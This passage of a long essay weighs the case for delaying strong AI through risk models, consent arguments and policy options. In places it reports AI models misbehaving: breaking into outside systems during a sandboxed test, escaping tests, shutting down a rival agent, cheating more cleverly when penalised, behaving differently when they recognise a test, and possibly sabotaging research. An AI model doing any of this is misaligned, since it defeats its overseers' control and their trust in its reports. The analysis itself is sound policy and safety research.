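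In their basic model, each level of technology has its own hazard rate of catastrophe. If humanity spends 50 years at levels with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 5%. Passing through them in 25 years would halve that risk. Stopping at one of those levels forever would make a catastrophe practically certain, because even a small yearly risk adds up. They also imagine a disaster that returned the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again.

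Growth can also make people safer. If γ is above 1, rich people gain little from more consumption and will give up more of it for safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise at first and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. If γ is 1 or less, people in the model never give up enough consumption, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

To illustrate this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year. Under these assumptions, the hazard rate peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for good. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise this chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

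This benefit is small compared with what many people hope to gain by delaying strong AI. By the same calculation, freezing all technology at today's level for ten years would lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points. If that delay cut the probability of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5%, it would easily be worthwhile. A delay confined to strong AI would also let people keep improving vaccines and getting richer.

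Much of the danger from strong AI may be step risk, which comes with the launch, rather than state risk. To model step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If developers move twice as fast, the hazard rate is 2^ζ times as high but lasts half as long, so the total danger is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. Doubling the speed lowers the total danger by 29% if ζ is 0.5 and doubles it if ζ is 2. Strong AI could resemble this last case if rushing leaves developers no time to learn from one failure before they build the next system.

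Good safety policy can make faster progress less dangerous, but the authors admit that real policy may be poor. They also give an example in which protective tools improve at a fixed pace, however fast other technology advances. In that example, humanity's chance of long-term survival falls to zero if dangerous technology speeds up enough. Supporters of delay fear something similar with alignment, where better models may not help researchers solve some problems any faster.

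In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Web Smith, writing in 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026), thinks this undermines much of the case for a technological pause. He concludes that we escape risk by moving faster, not by waiting.

However, the paper's main results concern progress in technology as a whole, and Smith applies them too broadly. In the 2024 version, the authors say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. They favour well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow overall progress. A short delay of frontier models could be such a measure, unless so many scientists depend on new models that the delay would slow most other research too.

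### The 97% comparison

Jones ends *The A.I. Dilemma* by noting a limitation of his model, which treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse. A reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper used the same equivalence to test the person-affecting view.

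Suppose launching strong AI has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years. Suppose instead that the launch would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. In both cases, each person has a 3% chance of the long life, which averages out to 42 years, compared with 40 without strong AI. A simple count of life-years therefore favours both launches.

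Killing about eight billion people so that 250 million can live much longer would be monstrous. The reader argues that gambling on strong AI is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive, whereas the 250 million survivors could at least have children and rebuild. Anyone who rejects the certain killing should therefore reject the gamble too.

The reader adds that the problem also affects Bostrom's more detailed models, which often recommend launching at a lower but still substantial risk. A launch with a 19% risk, for example, gets the same score as one that would certainly kill about 1.6 billion people.

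Bostrom suggested in reply that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress. That difference might excuse a government that fails to stop a dangerous launch, but it hardly excuses the company that carries out the launch. He added that the killing would lead to very unequal outcomes, while everyone shares the same fate in the gamble. Some people might prefer the gamble for this reason, but it would still probably kill everyone.

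The comparison is a strong objection to judging a launch only by people's average lifespan. It doesn't refute every person-affecting view, because someone who counts only existing people can also care about their rights and what they want.

Many people alive today want humanity to continue. Another critic of Bostrom's paper imagines that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Nobody now alive would die any sooner, but the critic expects that almost any elected politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments care much more about current citizens than about future ones, since they spend less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people today, and leave large debts to later generations. But governments can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

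Bostrom's timing model can also include people's concern for humanity's survival. Suppose that each person now alive values that survival as much as 1,400 years of her own life, and that safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year. She should then accept an immediate launch only if the risk is below about 10%, compared with 19% without this concern. If she values humanity's survival at only 40 years of her life, the limit stays close to 19%, because the centuries of life she could gain from strong AI far outweigh those 40 years.

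Häggström doubts that most people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's models. He thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept in order to live to 1,000, she would probably reject the question rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He also objects that it would be paternalistic to launch strong AI, with everyone's life at stake, on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want.

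### Who has to agree

A patient who chooses risky surgery risks only her own life, but a company that launches strong AI would take the risk for everyone, including people who have never heard of the company. Häggström therefore argues that the company should first obtain informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for at least "a solid majority of the world's population". He criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

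Opponents of delay can reply that sick people haven't consented to waiting either. An earlier launch might save some of the millions who would die during a delay. If a majority votes to wait, a dying patient who would take the risk can't choose a launch on their own. Requiring consent for a launch but not for a delay therefore seems to favour healthy people.

Supporters of consent can answer that a launch would expose people to a new danger, while a delay would leave them with diseases they already face. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Bostrom used a similar distinction to defend his gamble against the 97% comparison, and here it counts against an early launch. This argument is less convincing if a government forbids a launch that would otherwise go ahead, because the government is then actively keeping a possible cure from patients who want it.

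A refusal is also easier to reverse. If most people say no this year, they can say yes next year, when the system may be safer, but they cannot take back a launch that kills everyone. Waiting does not help the patients who die in the meantime, which is a reason to ask again regularly and to get people good information about the risk quickly.

A majority can agree to a launch without every person consenting. If 60% of the world's 8.2 billion people agreed, 3.3 billion would not have. Young children can't give informed consent, and future people can't vote. A vote would give the decision some democratic legitimacy, which a decision by a few executives would lack, but people who are outvoted or absent would still need protection.

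Opinion polls could show whether a majority is likely to agree, but the result would depend heavily on the wording. Asking "Should companies wait until AI is safe?" leaves out the patients who might die in the meantime, while asking "Should governments delay a cure for cancer?" leaves out the danger and assumes that the cure will come. A fairer question would give the chance of catastrophe, the likely medical benefits, and how much a delay of a stated length would change each.

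Experts disagree about all these numbers, so pollsters would need to ask about several possibilities. Someone might accept a 1% chance that everyone dies but not a 10% chance, or be willing to wait two years but not twenty. If a majority agreed to a launch at a 1% risk, a company that believed the risk was 10% could not claim their consent.

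## What waiting buys in safety

Every calculation so far that favours a delay depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. People who agree that strong AI is dangerous still disagree about whether researchers could use extra time well and when they would need it.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Some opponents of delay think that slowing AI would slow safety research by just as much. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race to strong AI but gives two reasons someone might think this. First, safety researchers need advanced systems to study. A method that keeps a weak model honest may fail on a model clever enough to plan a deception. Second, advanced AI could do the research itself. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher as good as a human one and use it to align stronger systems,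 though it disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

Safety researchers need advanced systems to study, but this makes a slowdown useless only if they learn all they can from each model before the next one arrives. Suppose each generation of models offers ten useful findings, and researchers need a year to make them all. If a new generation arrives every two years, they spend the second year waiting, and a slowdown gains nothing. But if one arrives every three months, they make only two or three findings before the models are out of date. Doubling the interval to six months would let them make five.

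Present conditions look more like the three-month case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January, during a test that should have had no internet access. By then Anthropic had already built stronger models. If a developer can take seven months to notice a break-in by its own model, it probably has not learned everything it could from that model.

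The hope that AI will do safety research is a better argument for delaying later than for not delaying at all. If AI systems would make this research much faster, the best time to pause is when those systems exist and companies can assign them to safety instead of to the next model. But people would have to trust the systems' work. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, warns in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that AI systems could become able to sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves.

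Amodei takes a middle position. He thinks researchers had too little to study in 2023 but have plenty now, because today's models can act on their own, deceive people and cheat. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) gives evidence for this view. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard way of training models on human feedback, reports that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Researchers could hardly have studied this in models too weak to hide their cheating.

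A sceptic could object that today's models may seem as uninformative in 2029 as those of 2023 now seem to Amodei. His best answer is that models now fail in the ways people fear from strong AI, only with less power. He thinks a swarm like the one that escaped from OpenAI's tests could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable and no better aligned. If he is right, learning to prevent such failures is useful even if stronger models bring new ones. But studying many failures doesn't guarantee that the repairs will work on stronger models.

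Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic, and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have worked out what a halt would involve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call alignment research "too nascent" and the problem too difficult to solve in time. They want a halt until researchers solve the critical problems, which could take decades. Their draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many. People could keep using and studying existing models, but nobody could train a much larger one.

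Scher and colleagues agree with some opponents of delay that work on weaker systems may not solve the hardest problems. Those opponents conclude that developers should build stronger systems to study those problems. Scher and colleagues argue against this because they expect the hardest problems to appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Developers would then need a solution before building such a system, since they could not learn by trial and error.

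They support their pessimism by noting that developers have not solved far easier problems. Users can still trick frontier models into breaking their rules, and models still lie and cheat despite their developers' efforts. These failures show that present methods are poor, but they are weaker evidence about what researchers could achieve in ten unhurried years, because developers have worked on these problems while racing to release the next model.

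A halt of several decades would be very bad for people now alive, but their interests do not rule it out if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Even in Bostrom's model, a wait of about 31 years is justified if the risk starts at 95% and falls by only 1% a year.

### State risk and step risk in AI development

Extra time can also be dangerous. Running a model that might escape control is a state risk, which grows the longer the model runs. Training a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody yet knows, is a step risk, which arises each time developers take such a step. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and may leave step risk unchanged.

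Suppose developers will train five more generations of models before they reach strong AI, each generation carries a 2% risk, and each month of running the models adds another 0.1%. If the developers finish in 10 months, the total risk is about 11%. If they take 30 months, it is about 13%. The slower schedule is safer only if researchers use the extra 20 months to cut these risks by more than about 15%.

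A complete pause stops the step risk while it lasts, but the state risk continues unless people switch the existing models off. A pause therefore does the least harm when those models are weak, and is most useful if much of the danger is still to come and researchers are learning how to reduce it.

### A ceiling and a deadline

The economist Li Gan turns these ideas into a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

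An AI company divides its computing power among three uses. At full speed, 45% serves customers, 50% goes to research that makes models more capable and 5% goes to safety research. The total doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the danger from every later model:

hazard rate = (state risk per month + step risk per month) × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard rate. The total step risk depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast.

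A regulator must then commit to two limits without knowing how productive safety research will be. The first is a risk ceiling, under which the hazard rate must never exceed about 5% a month for the three leading companies together, or 1.6% for each. The second is a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, in case a rival overtakes the companies.

Whether both promises are possible depends on how long the necessary research takes:

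1. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Cutting it 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings, because 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
3. With 5% of computing power, safety research halves the danger every eight months. With all of it, research goes only 2.74 times as fast, so a halving takes 2.9 months.
4. Companies therefore need at least 17 months of research with all their computing power.

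The 18 months of development and the permitted year of delay give them 30 months, so the 17 months they need looks feasible. If research were only half as productive, they would need about 34 months and would have to break one of the promises. Below 57% of the assumed productivity, they could not keep both promises under any policy.

The three views of safety research are different guesses about this productivity. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, productivity is now so low that a regulator who cares about safety must give up the deadline. Amodei thinks it has risen greatly since 2023. Those who say safety research needs stronger models expect it to keep rising as models become more capable, which affects when a pause would be most useful.

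### Learning first, and what customers lose

Gan suggests a policy called "learn, then replay". For the first 12 months, companies put all their computing power into safety research. They then develop stronger models along the path they would otherwise have taken, but a year later. Because their computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, they can match the original pace of research with an eighth of it instead of half, and they use the rest for safety.

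This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed with research as productive as assumed.

Safety would be expensive for customers, who would get no service for two and a half years. If the regulator could be sure that research was fully as productive as assumed, a cheaper version would be enough. Companies would learn for seven and a half months and then give customers 39% of the computing power. At the assumed productivity, the results are:

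| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare power into safety | 2% | All | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then resume most services | 8% | About half | 4.1% |

The five-year losses look small because most of the value in the model comes after strong AI arrives, when services are far better and more plentiful. A dying patient or a company that needs income this year would care more about the two-year figures. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the policy. A company with no customers for two and a half years could hardly pay for that growth without support from investors or a government.

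The ceiling on the hazard rate would give little protection by itself. If the companies stayed exactly at it for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The risk under "learn, then replay" is much lower because the hazard rate stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

### Where the model's numbers come from

Gan takes the main figures, including the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year of delay, from the AI Futures Project. These are judgements, and the group gives the first two "for the sake of example". The group also supposes that good regulation could lower the risk to about 40%. Gan treats this regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the risk that much. Each month of research at the usual 5% share has to remove 8.3% of all later danger, or 64%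 in a year. Gan therefore assumes that waiting makes AI safer.

Gan's reasoning about limits is more reliable than the figures. Nobody can promise both a strict limit on danger and a short delay without some evidence about how much safety research achieves. If research achieves less than expected, the danger or the delay will exceed what was promised. Companies that slowed down just enough to stay under the limit would be 12 months late if research were as productive as assumed, 25 months late if it were half as productive and 52 months late if it were a quarter as productive.

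The starting risk matters less for this result. When Gan reruns the scenario with a risk of 25%, 10% or 5% at full speed and lowers the ceiling in proportion, the productivity needed to keep both promises stays the same. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, a lower starting risk would make it easier to meet.

### Early months and late months

Gan compares pauses at different times by weighing the danger research would remove against the danger of pausing. The calculation uses the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time. A cumulative hazard of 1.386 gives a 75% probability of catastrophe, since 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75.

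At the start, the full cumulative hazard of 1.386 is still ahead. A month of research with the usual share going to safety cuts it by about 8.6%, while another month with the existing model adds only 0.002. The net reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. If the company also moves its capability research into safety during that month, the probability falls by more than 6 points.

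In this model, a month of waiting does less good the later it comes. By the sixteenth month, the existing AI system is dangerous to keep running and little of the danger still lies ahead, so another month at the usual share of safety research does more harm than good. The last three months of development contain three-quarters of the danger, but the best time to prepare for them is more than a year earlier.

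Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion. In his two-phase model, a pause achieves the most once strong AI exists. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures, but the project also prefers late delays. It argues that the time would be more valuable then because smarter AI systems would help with alignment and government.

The main assumption that separates them is how much better safety research becomes as models improve. In Gan's basic version it stays equally productive, and everything that researchers learn from early models still protects people from later ones. Gan also tests a 12-month pause under less favourable assumptions:

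| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting noticeably improves safety only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, starting nine months too soon raises the risk by just three points. But Bostrom assumes a far larger improvement in research than Gan tests. In his main scenario, safety research lowers risk by perhaps 5% a year before strong AI exists and at a rate of 70% a year just afterwards. On Gan's scale, that makes research more than twenty times as productive.

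The two models also cover different periods. Gan's begins with AI that can already replace every software engineer, and in the basic version all danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts. Bostrom's late pause begins at about that point, and all the danger in his model comes from the launch that follows. An "early" pause for Gan would therefore come late in Bostrom's first phase, with models much more capable than today's. Neither result shows whether a pause would be better in 2026 or 2028. Gan finds that a late delay can be worthwhile if danger continues after the final milestone, because knowledge gained at the end then protects everyone living afterward.

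A regulator who waits for the most productive moment to pause also takes a risk. If the hazard rate passes the ceiling in month 13, a pause in month 15 cannot undo the danger people have already faced. If the best moment for a pause lasts only a few weeks, the regulator could easily miss it.

### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project offers four ways for the US government to pace AI, from the easiest to the most difficult to carry out:

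- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies could, for example, have to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research.
- A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as 1% a month, as estimated by independent assessors.

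The pause is a stopgap, and in its simplest form it stops safety research too. Gan finds that a 12-month pause does much more good if companies move the freed computing power into safety work than if they use it to sell more services.

Requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety research would fund that research directly, but companies could pass off capability research as safety work. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the results and most of the code, so competitors could use any capability discoveries for free. Companies might then keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, making those experiments less relevant to their strongest models.

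The rule about older models would slow research most when capabilities were rising fastest. It would also postpone when a misaligned model could influence its successor's training. In Gan's model, though, much of the delay comes near the end, when AI models are most dangerous to keep running. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, compared with 5 for minimum shares.

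The AI Futures Project thinks that a limit on risk would be best if the government could run it well. Companies could continue development when they had strong evidence of safety, and they would have a reason to choose safer designs even if those were less efficient. But a limit of 1% a month would still allow an enormous risk. US aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Assessors would also have to estimate a danger that nobody knows how to measure, while companies put heavy pressure on them to keep the estimates low.

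The group wants aggressive pacing to begin no later than when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all want to try moderate versions immediately so that auditors and companies gain experience. Christiano goes further and says developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight to slow down sharply later.

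### Whether safety methods are improving

Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its own models have risen, whereas the danger from each new generation should stay level or fall if safety methods were keeping up. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own in summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low" in February 2026 but raised the rating to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (Anthropic raises its frontier AI risk rating by one level). In one test, several AI agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

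In Gan's terms, the danger depends both on how harmful a model would be without protection and on how much protection researchers have added. A rating can therefore get worse even while safety methods improve, if the potential harm grows faster than the protection.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

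The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, but it is still worrying evidence about the pace of safety research. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they improve, unless researchers develop better methods in time.

Safety tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that models may recognise tests more often than researchers realise and behave differently in them. A fall in bad behaviour could then mean that a model is safer, or only that it is better at spotting tests. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models to do well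 on those tests without making them safer elsewhere.

Capabilities, meanwhile, are improving faster. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, and METR thinks AI's help explains much of the increase. The estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

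METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says that those models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A policy that starts a delay at such a threshold could start it late, because even experts with access to a company's data may disagree about whether its models have passed the threshold.

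The same AI could also speed up safety research. Suppose it makes capability research twice as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast. Safety researchers would make discoveries faster than before, but a quarter fewer for each given advance in capabilities. Capability research may well benefit more, because developers can automatically check whether a program runs or a proof is correct, but not whether a model has the right aims.

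AI already helps with some kinds of safety work. After Anthropic learned of four break-ins by its models, it searched about 481 million records of AI activity for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed almost 400 years of full-time work. The search found the four known break-ins and no others as serious.

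A search like this can show researchers where a model has misbehaved, but they still have to work out how to train the next one not to. It can also miss incidents, as an earlier AI-assisted search did when it overlooked the records containing the fourth break-in. A model that reviews closely related models may overlook the same problems they do.

Better measurements of what safety research achieves could make a delay less disruptive as well as safer, because a regulator who was sure the research was productive could let customers keep more of their services. Researchers could start measuring this now, with the models they already have.

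## Whether society can adapt before the technology exists

Even if researchers learned to give strong AI exactly the aims its developers intend, courts, schools and employers would have to change how they work, and criminals would have new tools. Supporters and opponents of delay often agree that society is not ready for this. Some opponents think that waiting cannot make it ready:

1. Nobody can foresee the most important effects of a technology until many people use it.
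2. People who prepare without this knowledge will mostly prepare for the wrong things.
3. Nobody can use strong AI during a delay.
4. So society will be no better prepared after a delay than before it.

Parts of this argument have well-known defenders. OpenAI says in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that society should get used to AI through gradual releases. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully plan very far ahead.

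Supporters of delay worry that strong AI may become enormously powerful before institutions can adapt, since institutions take years to respond to something new. Some of the harm it could do in the meantime would be permanent, so they conclude that developers should slow down until institutions can keep up. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, contains the best-known version of this worry, although in it he asked for faster laws rather than slower AI.

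People may learn to adapt to AI only by using it, and they may also learn slowly. If both are true, the best policy may be to release AI in small steps with long gaps between them. People would learn little about stronger models during a ten-year pause in releases, but if a new model came out every month, they would have no time to learn from one before the next arrived.

### Collingridge's dilemma

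David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people rarely learn of a technology's harms while they can still change the technology to prevent them. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary of the early years: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later, everyone can see the harms, but change has become slow and expensive.

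People learn about a new technology's harms late because the technology is still changing. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, its effects become clear only after companies have turned it into products that many people rely on. An employer who tries an AI bookkeeper for a month can easily switch back to a human. After ten years of using one, the employer may find that the human bookkeepers have retired and nobody has trained new ones.

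The dilemma doesn't settle whether to delay strong AI. A delay keeps the technology easy to control but reveals little about its effects, which become clearer after release, when control is harder. Much depends on how long people have between discovering a harm and losing the ability to prevent it. If a harm becomes visible two years after release and passing a law takes another three, the law arrives five years after release. That leaves five years to spare if the technology becomes hard to remove after ten years, but it is a year too late if the technology becomes hard to remove after four.

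Collingridge himself proposed choosing technologies and arrangements that are easy to correct after a mistake. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system, for example, or refuse a contract that makes it hard to change supplier. Neither precaution requires anyone to predict what will go wrong, so the argument's second premise is too strong.

### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing AI in steps so that society can learn from each step before the next. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI said a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

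The argument depends on AI improving gradually. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company once expected strong AI to arrive in a sudden leap. Developers who expect a leap should treat weaker systems as practice and be more cautious with them than the systems' abilities seem to require, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back a text generator called GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each release how to make the next one safer. But it admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

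Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in a post, according to Fortune (2025). He thought the post favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The release of GPT-2 suggests that caution and gradual release are compatible, since OpenAI published larger and larger versions over nine months before it released the full model.

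Brundage's worry about the burden of proof is serious. If developers may release any model that nobody has proved dangerous, people will discover some dangers by being harmed, but if developers must first prove that a model is completely safe, they may never release anything. OpenAI mentions some options in between, such as giving a risky model only to trusted users, or releasing technologies that an AI has developed but not the AI itself.

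The case for iterative deployment is a better argument against secrecy than against delay. It counts against a company that works in private for ten years and then suddenly releases strong AI. But if people need more time to learn from each release, it supports waiting longer before the next one.

Altman and Pachocki (2026), two of OpenAI's leaders, call in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed so that society's defences can keep pace. They compare AI to cars, which became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seat belts, driving licences, crash tests and traffic laws. Societies learned what cars required by using them, and many people died before these measures were in place. Learning this way was tolerable only because no single crash threatened a whole country.

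### Slow adoption and fast use

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have plenty of time to adapt. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slow process of organisations learning to use those products. Their main example is electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, reorganise the work and train people differently. They think AI will also take decades to transform the economy, however fast the methods improve.

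"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI adoption will be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One of its examples is a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already noticed the problem. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

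The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Such surveys can exaggerate how much has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown considerably since then. The doctors also illustrate a problem with relying on slow adoption, since AI can spread quickly even when institutions learn about it slowly. A hospital that buys a system can test it, train its staff and record what goes wrong, but it may learn nothing when a doctor consults a chatbot on her phone.

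Slow adoption also gives little protection against criminals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm with a new model without first reorganising a company around it.

Their view seems to leave room for some preparation for strong AI. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, takes them to mean that AI safety laws written now would regulate the wrong things.

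Narayanan and Kapoor do want society to prepare. They recommend early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and rules that require companies to report harm. These measures would be useful even if their forecast is wrong. They object mainly to drastic restrictions based on predictions about superintelligence, so their work gives little support to the claim that society cannot prepare at all.

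The AI Futures Project adds that people often regret starting too late, even on distant problems. Its examples include antibiotic resistance and the US national debt. These examples give good reason not to neglect a problem people already understand, but they are weaker evidence that people can prepare for a problem they don't understand.

### When people cannot learn from mistakes

To learn from a mistake, people have to notice the harm, find its cause and change what they do before the harm recurs. Automated trading probably contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices briefly fell by about 9%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the crash as a failure that regulators learned from, because regulators then introduced new curbs such as automatic trading halts. The crash happened too fast for people to prevent, but prices soon recovered and regulators had time to respond.

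Strong AI could cause harm that leaves no second chance. A group of AI agents might break into thousands of systems overnight, before anyone understood what was happening. If every country used the same faulty software, none would be able to help the others. Nobody could recall an engineered virus once it began to spread.

If society needed five serious failures before it learned to manage strong AI, and each had a 10% chance of being so bad that society couldn't recover, the chance of surviving all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. If tests and emergency drills taught some of the same lessons, so that only two real failures were necessary, the chance would rise to 81%. Even imperfect preparation could therefore be very valuable. The benefit would be much smaller if each failure had only a 1% chance of being that bad, because the chance of surviving all five would already be 95%.

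### Laws that arrive too late

Amodei thinks governments move slowly compared with AI. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time.

Amodei also takes Collingridge's dilemma seriously. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought future models might help people make biological weapons, but did not know exactly how the danger would appear or how to test for it. Amodei feared that an early law would impose pointless duties and miss the most important risks. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. He warns that if a company fixes its requirements too early, 95% of its compliance work could go toward requirements that turn out to matter little.

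Anthropic supported laws, such as California's SB 53, that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Lawmakers can write rules like these before they know what will go wrong, because the rules produce the information they will need to write later laws.

By June 2026, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for stricter laws, mainly because of the cybersecurity threats from Anthropic's Mythos model. Under his proposal, independent experts would test powerful models for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block unsafe models as it can ground unsafe aircraft. But he did not want lawmakers to adopt more extreme measures before the dangers that would justify them had appeared. Three months later, he asked the whole industry to slow down.

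Amodei's change of mind supports both claims about preparation. He learned things from stronger models that he could not have learned by waiting in 2023. But he worried that governments' first actions were at least a year behind AI, and thought AI might take only another year or two to become what he calls a "country of geniuses." A law that Congress began in June 2026 could come too late if it took three years to take effect. Lawmakers could save time by creating general powers in advance, such as the power to block a release, and letting a regulator update the tests.

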